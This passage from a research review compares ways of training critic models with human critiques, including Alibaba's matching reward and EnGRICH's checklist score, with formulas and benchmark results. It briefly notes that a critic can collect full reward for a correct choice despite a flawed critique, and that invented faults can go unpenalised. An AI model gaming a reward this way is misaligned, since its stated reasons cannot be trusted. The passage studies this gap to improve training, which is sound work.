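| Then PPO, filtered pairs | 63.28 | 6.07 | 19.26% | 6.33 |

The first column shows how well the critic's scores for answers track people's scores, where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 gave both ratings, which are out of 10. The pass rate covers mathematics and code.

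GPT-4 rated the critiques higher after reinforcement learning with the filter than after imitation alone, but lower when the filter was left out. The effect on revisions was smaller, which is odd for a filter based on revisions, and the pass rate in mathematics and code never rose above the level reached by imitation. GPT-4 had also influenced the preferences, so its ratings aren't an independent check.

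The ablation shows what revision results can add to critique preferences. It includes no critic trained on revision results alone, so we can't tell from it what the preferences can add.

### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Two projects from 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *EnGRICH*, made much greater use of human critiques. Both trained models to compare two answers and explain which is better. The "outcome" here is the model's choice between the answers, not a revision. On HelpSteer3, human votes determine the correct choice, so even an "outcome-only" model learns from people's opinions of the answers, though not from their critiques.

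A model choosing between two responses can pick the better one half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that even when strong models chose correctly, their critiques often failed to match the human critique, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If training rewards only the correct choice, these critiques still earn the full reward.

Their method extracts the main points from the human critique and from the model's critique. P is the share of the model's points that match a human point, and Q is the share of the human points that the model covers. The similarity is

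S = 2PQ / (P + Q).

The reward is 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and 1 + λ for a right choice with S above 0.5, where λ is between 0 and 1. Output in the wrong format gets −1. Suppose the human critique makes three points and the model matches two of them. If the model makes four points in all, S is 0.57 and a right choice earns the λ bonus. If it makes six, S falls to 0.44 and a right choice earns only 1.

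Models may be much better at recognising that two critiques agree than at working out whether one of them is right, which would help explain why the human text is useful. In a very small test, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 model critiques as sound or flawed, then asked other models to do the same. GPT-5-mini classified 24 correctly unaided, and 42 when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 correctly unaided and 45 with the comparison.

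On HelpSteer3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the matching reward chose the better answer 73.81% of the time, compared with 71.25% for the same model trained only on choices. The matching reward also helped on the other six benchmarks. The average gain is 3.2 points according to the paper's printed averages, but 1.9 points when recalculated from its seven benchmark scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made better revisions when it used critiques from the model trained with the matching reward.

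### Turning human critiques into checklists

Li and colleagues took a different approach to matching in *EnGRICH*. A language model turned human critiques into short checklists, and a second model learned to write similar checklists for new pairs of answers. A third model then marked whether the critique covered each item correctly (m items), missed it (u items) or got it wrong (e items). The score is

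q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and a right choice earns 1 + λq. If a critique covers two items correctly, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the last item instead of getting it wrong would raise q to 0.67, so an error costs more than an omission.

This applies only to items on the checklist. A made-up fault that isn't on the checklist doesn't lower a critique's score. Alibaba's similarity measure does lower the score for any point that doesn't match the human critique, but that includes real faults the human critic overlooked, so neither formula measures false objections directly.

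*EnGRICH* also uses the checklist when all of the model's attempts choose the wrong answer and would otherwise earn the same reward. It then shows the model which items one of its critiques missed or got wrong and has it try again, without revealing which answer is better. If the model now chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the old one, and the model can learn from the difference in reward.

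Li and colleagues compared the methods on HelpSteer3 and six other benchmarks. The table shows how often each model chose the better answer.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-4B, all seven | Gemma3-12B, HelpSteer3 | Gemma3-12B, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reward only | 75.16% | 65.93% | 75.78% | 67.44% |
| Alibaba's matching reward | 75.00% | 66.25% | 75.62% | 67.21% |
| *EnGRICH* | 77.06% | 69.22% | 77.71% | 70.32% |

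*EnGRICH* beat choice-only training by about two points on HelpSteer3 and three on average. But the matching reward from Alibaba, which had helped on every benchmark in its developers' tests, made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues used different base models and a third as many human critiques, and they were testing a rival method, so this isn't an exact replication. It still suggests that the benefit of human critiques depends heavily on how a project uses them.

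In another test, two models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, revised answers to mathematics, coding and general requests using critiques from each method. Critiques from *EnGRICH* led to larger gains over the unrevised answers than critiques from the other methods.

### How much do the human critiques add?

Li and colleagues used the same 60,000 pairs of answers and the same correct choices throughout, but varied the number of human critiques between 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The critic's choices and critiques both improved steadily as the number increased. This is the clearest evidence that human critiques can improve a critic beyond what an outcome signal achieves alone, at least when the outcome is a choice between two answers.

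The checklist score, which rewards matching human critiques, seems to affect the explanation more than the choice. When Li and colleagues removed it from the reward for Gemma3-12B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell only from 77.71% to 76.74%. But the share of correct choices whose critiques did not match the human ones rose from 17% to 26%. That measure favours a model trained to match human critiques, so the revision tests are better evidence that the critiques improved.

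Rewarding agreement with human critiques helped little when only some of the training examples had critiques and the reward was limited to those examples. Li and colleagues used the checklists on just the 12,000 pairs with human critiques and rewarded only the choice on the other 48,000. The average over the seven benchmarks was 67.4%, the same as with no human critiques. Wang and colleagues used a matching reward on half the examples and got a worse result than with the choice reward throughout, which they attributed to the inconsistency between the two rewards. Their matching reward did beat the choice reward when every training example had a human critique. With mixed data, both projects did better when they trained a model on the human critiques to supply a similar reward for the remaining examples. Most examples in their main experiments had no human critique, so much of the "human"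 signal came from a model's prediction of what people would have said.

The evidence is thinnest for critics trained on revisions. Critique-RL and MultiCritique used revision results but no critiques written by people, while the two 2026 projects used human critiques but trained on choices. A verdict, like a choice, can be right for the wrong reason. Training a critic to match human critiques might correct this, and might help most on writing tasks, which have no answer key. But human critiques contain some advice that a solver can't use, and a critic rewarded for repeating it could become less helpful.
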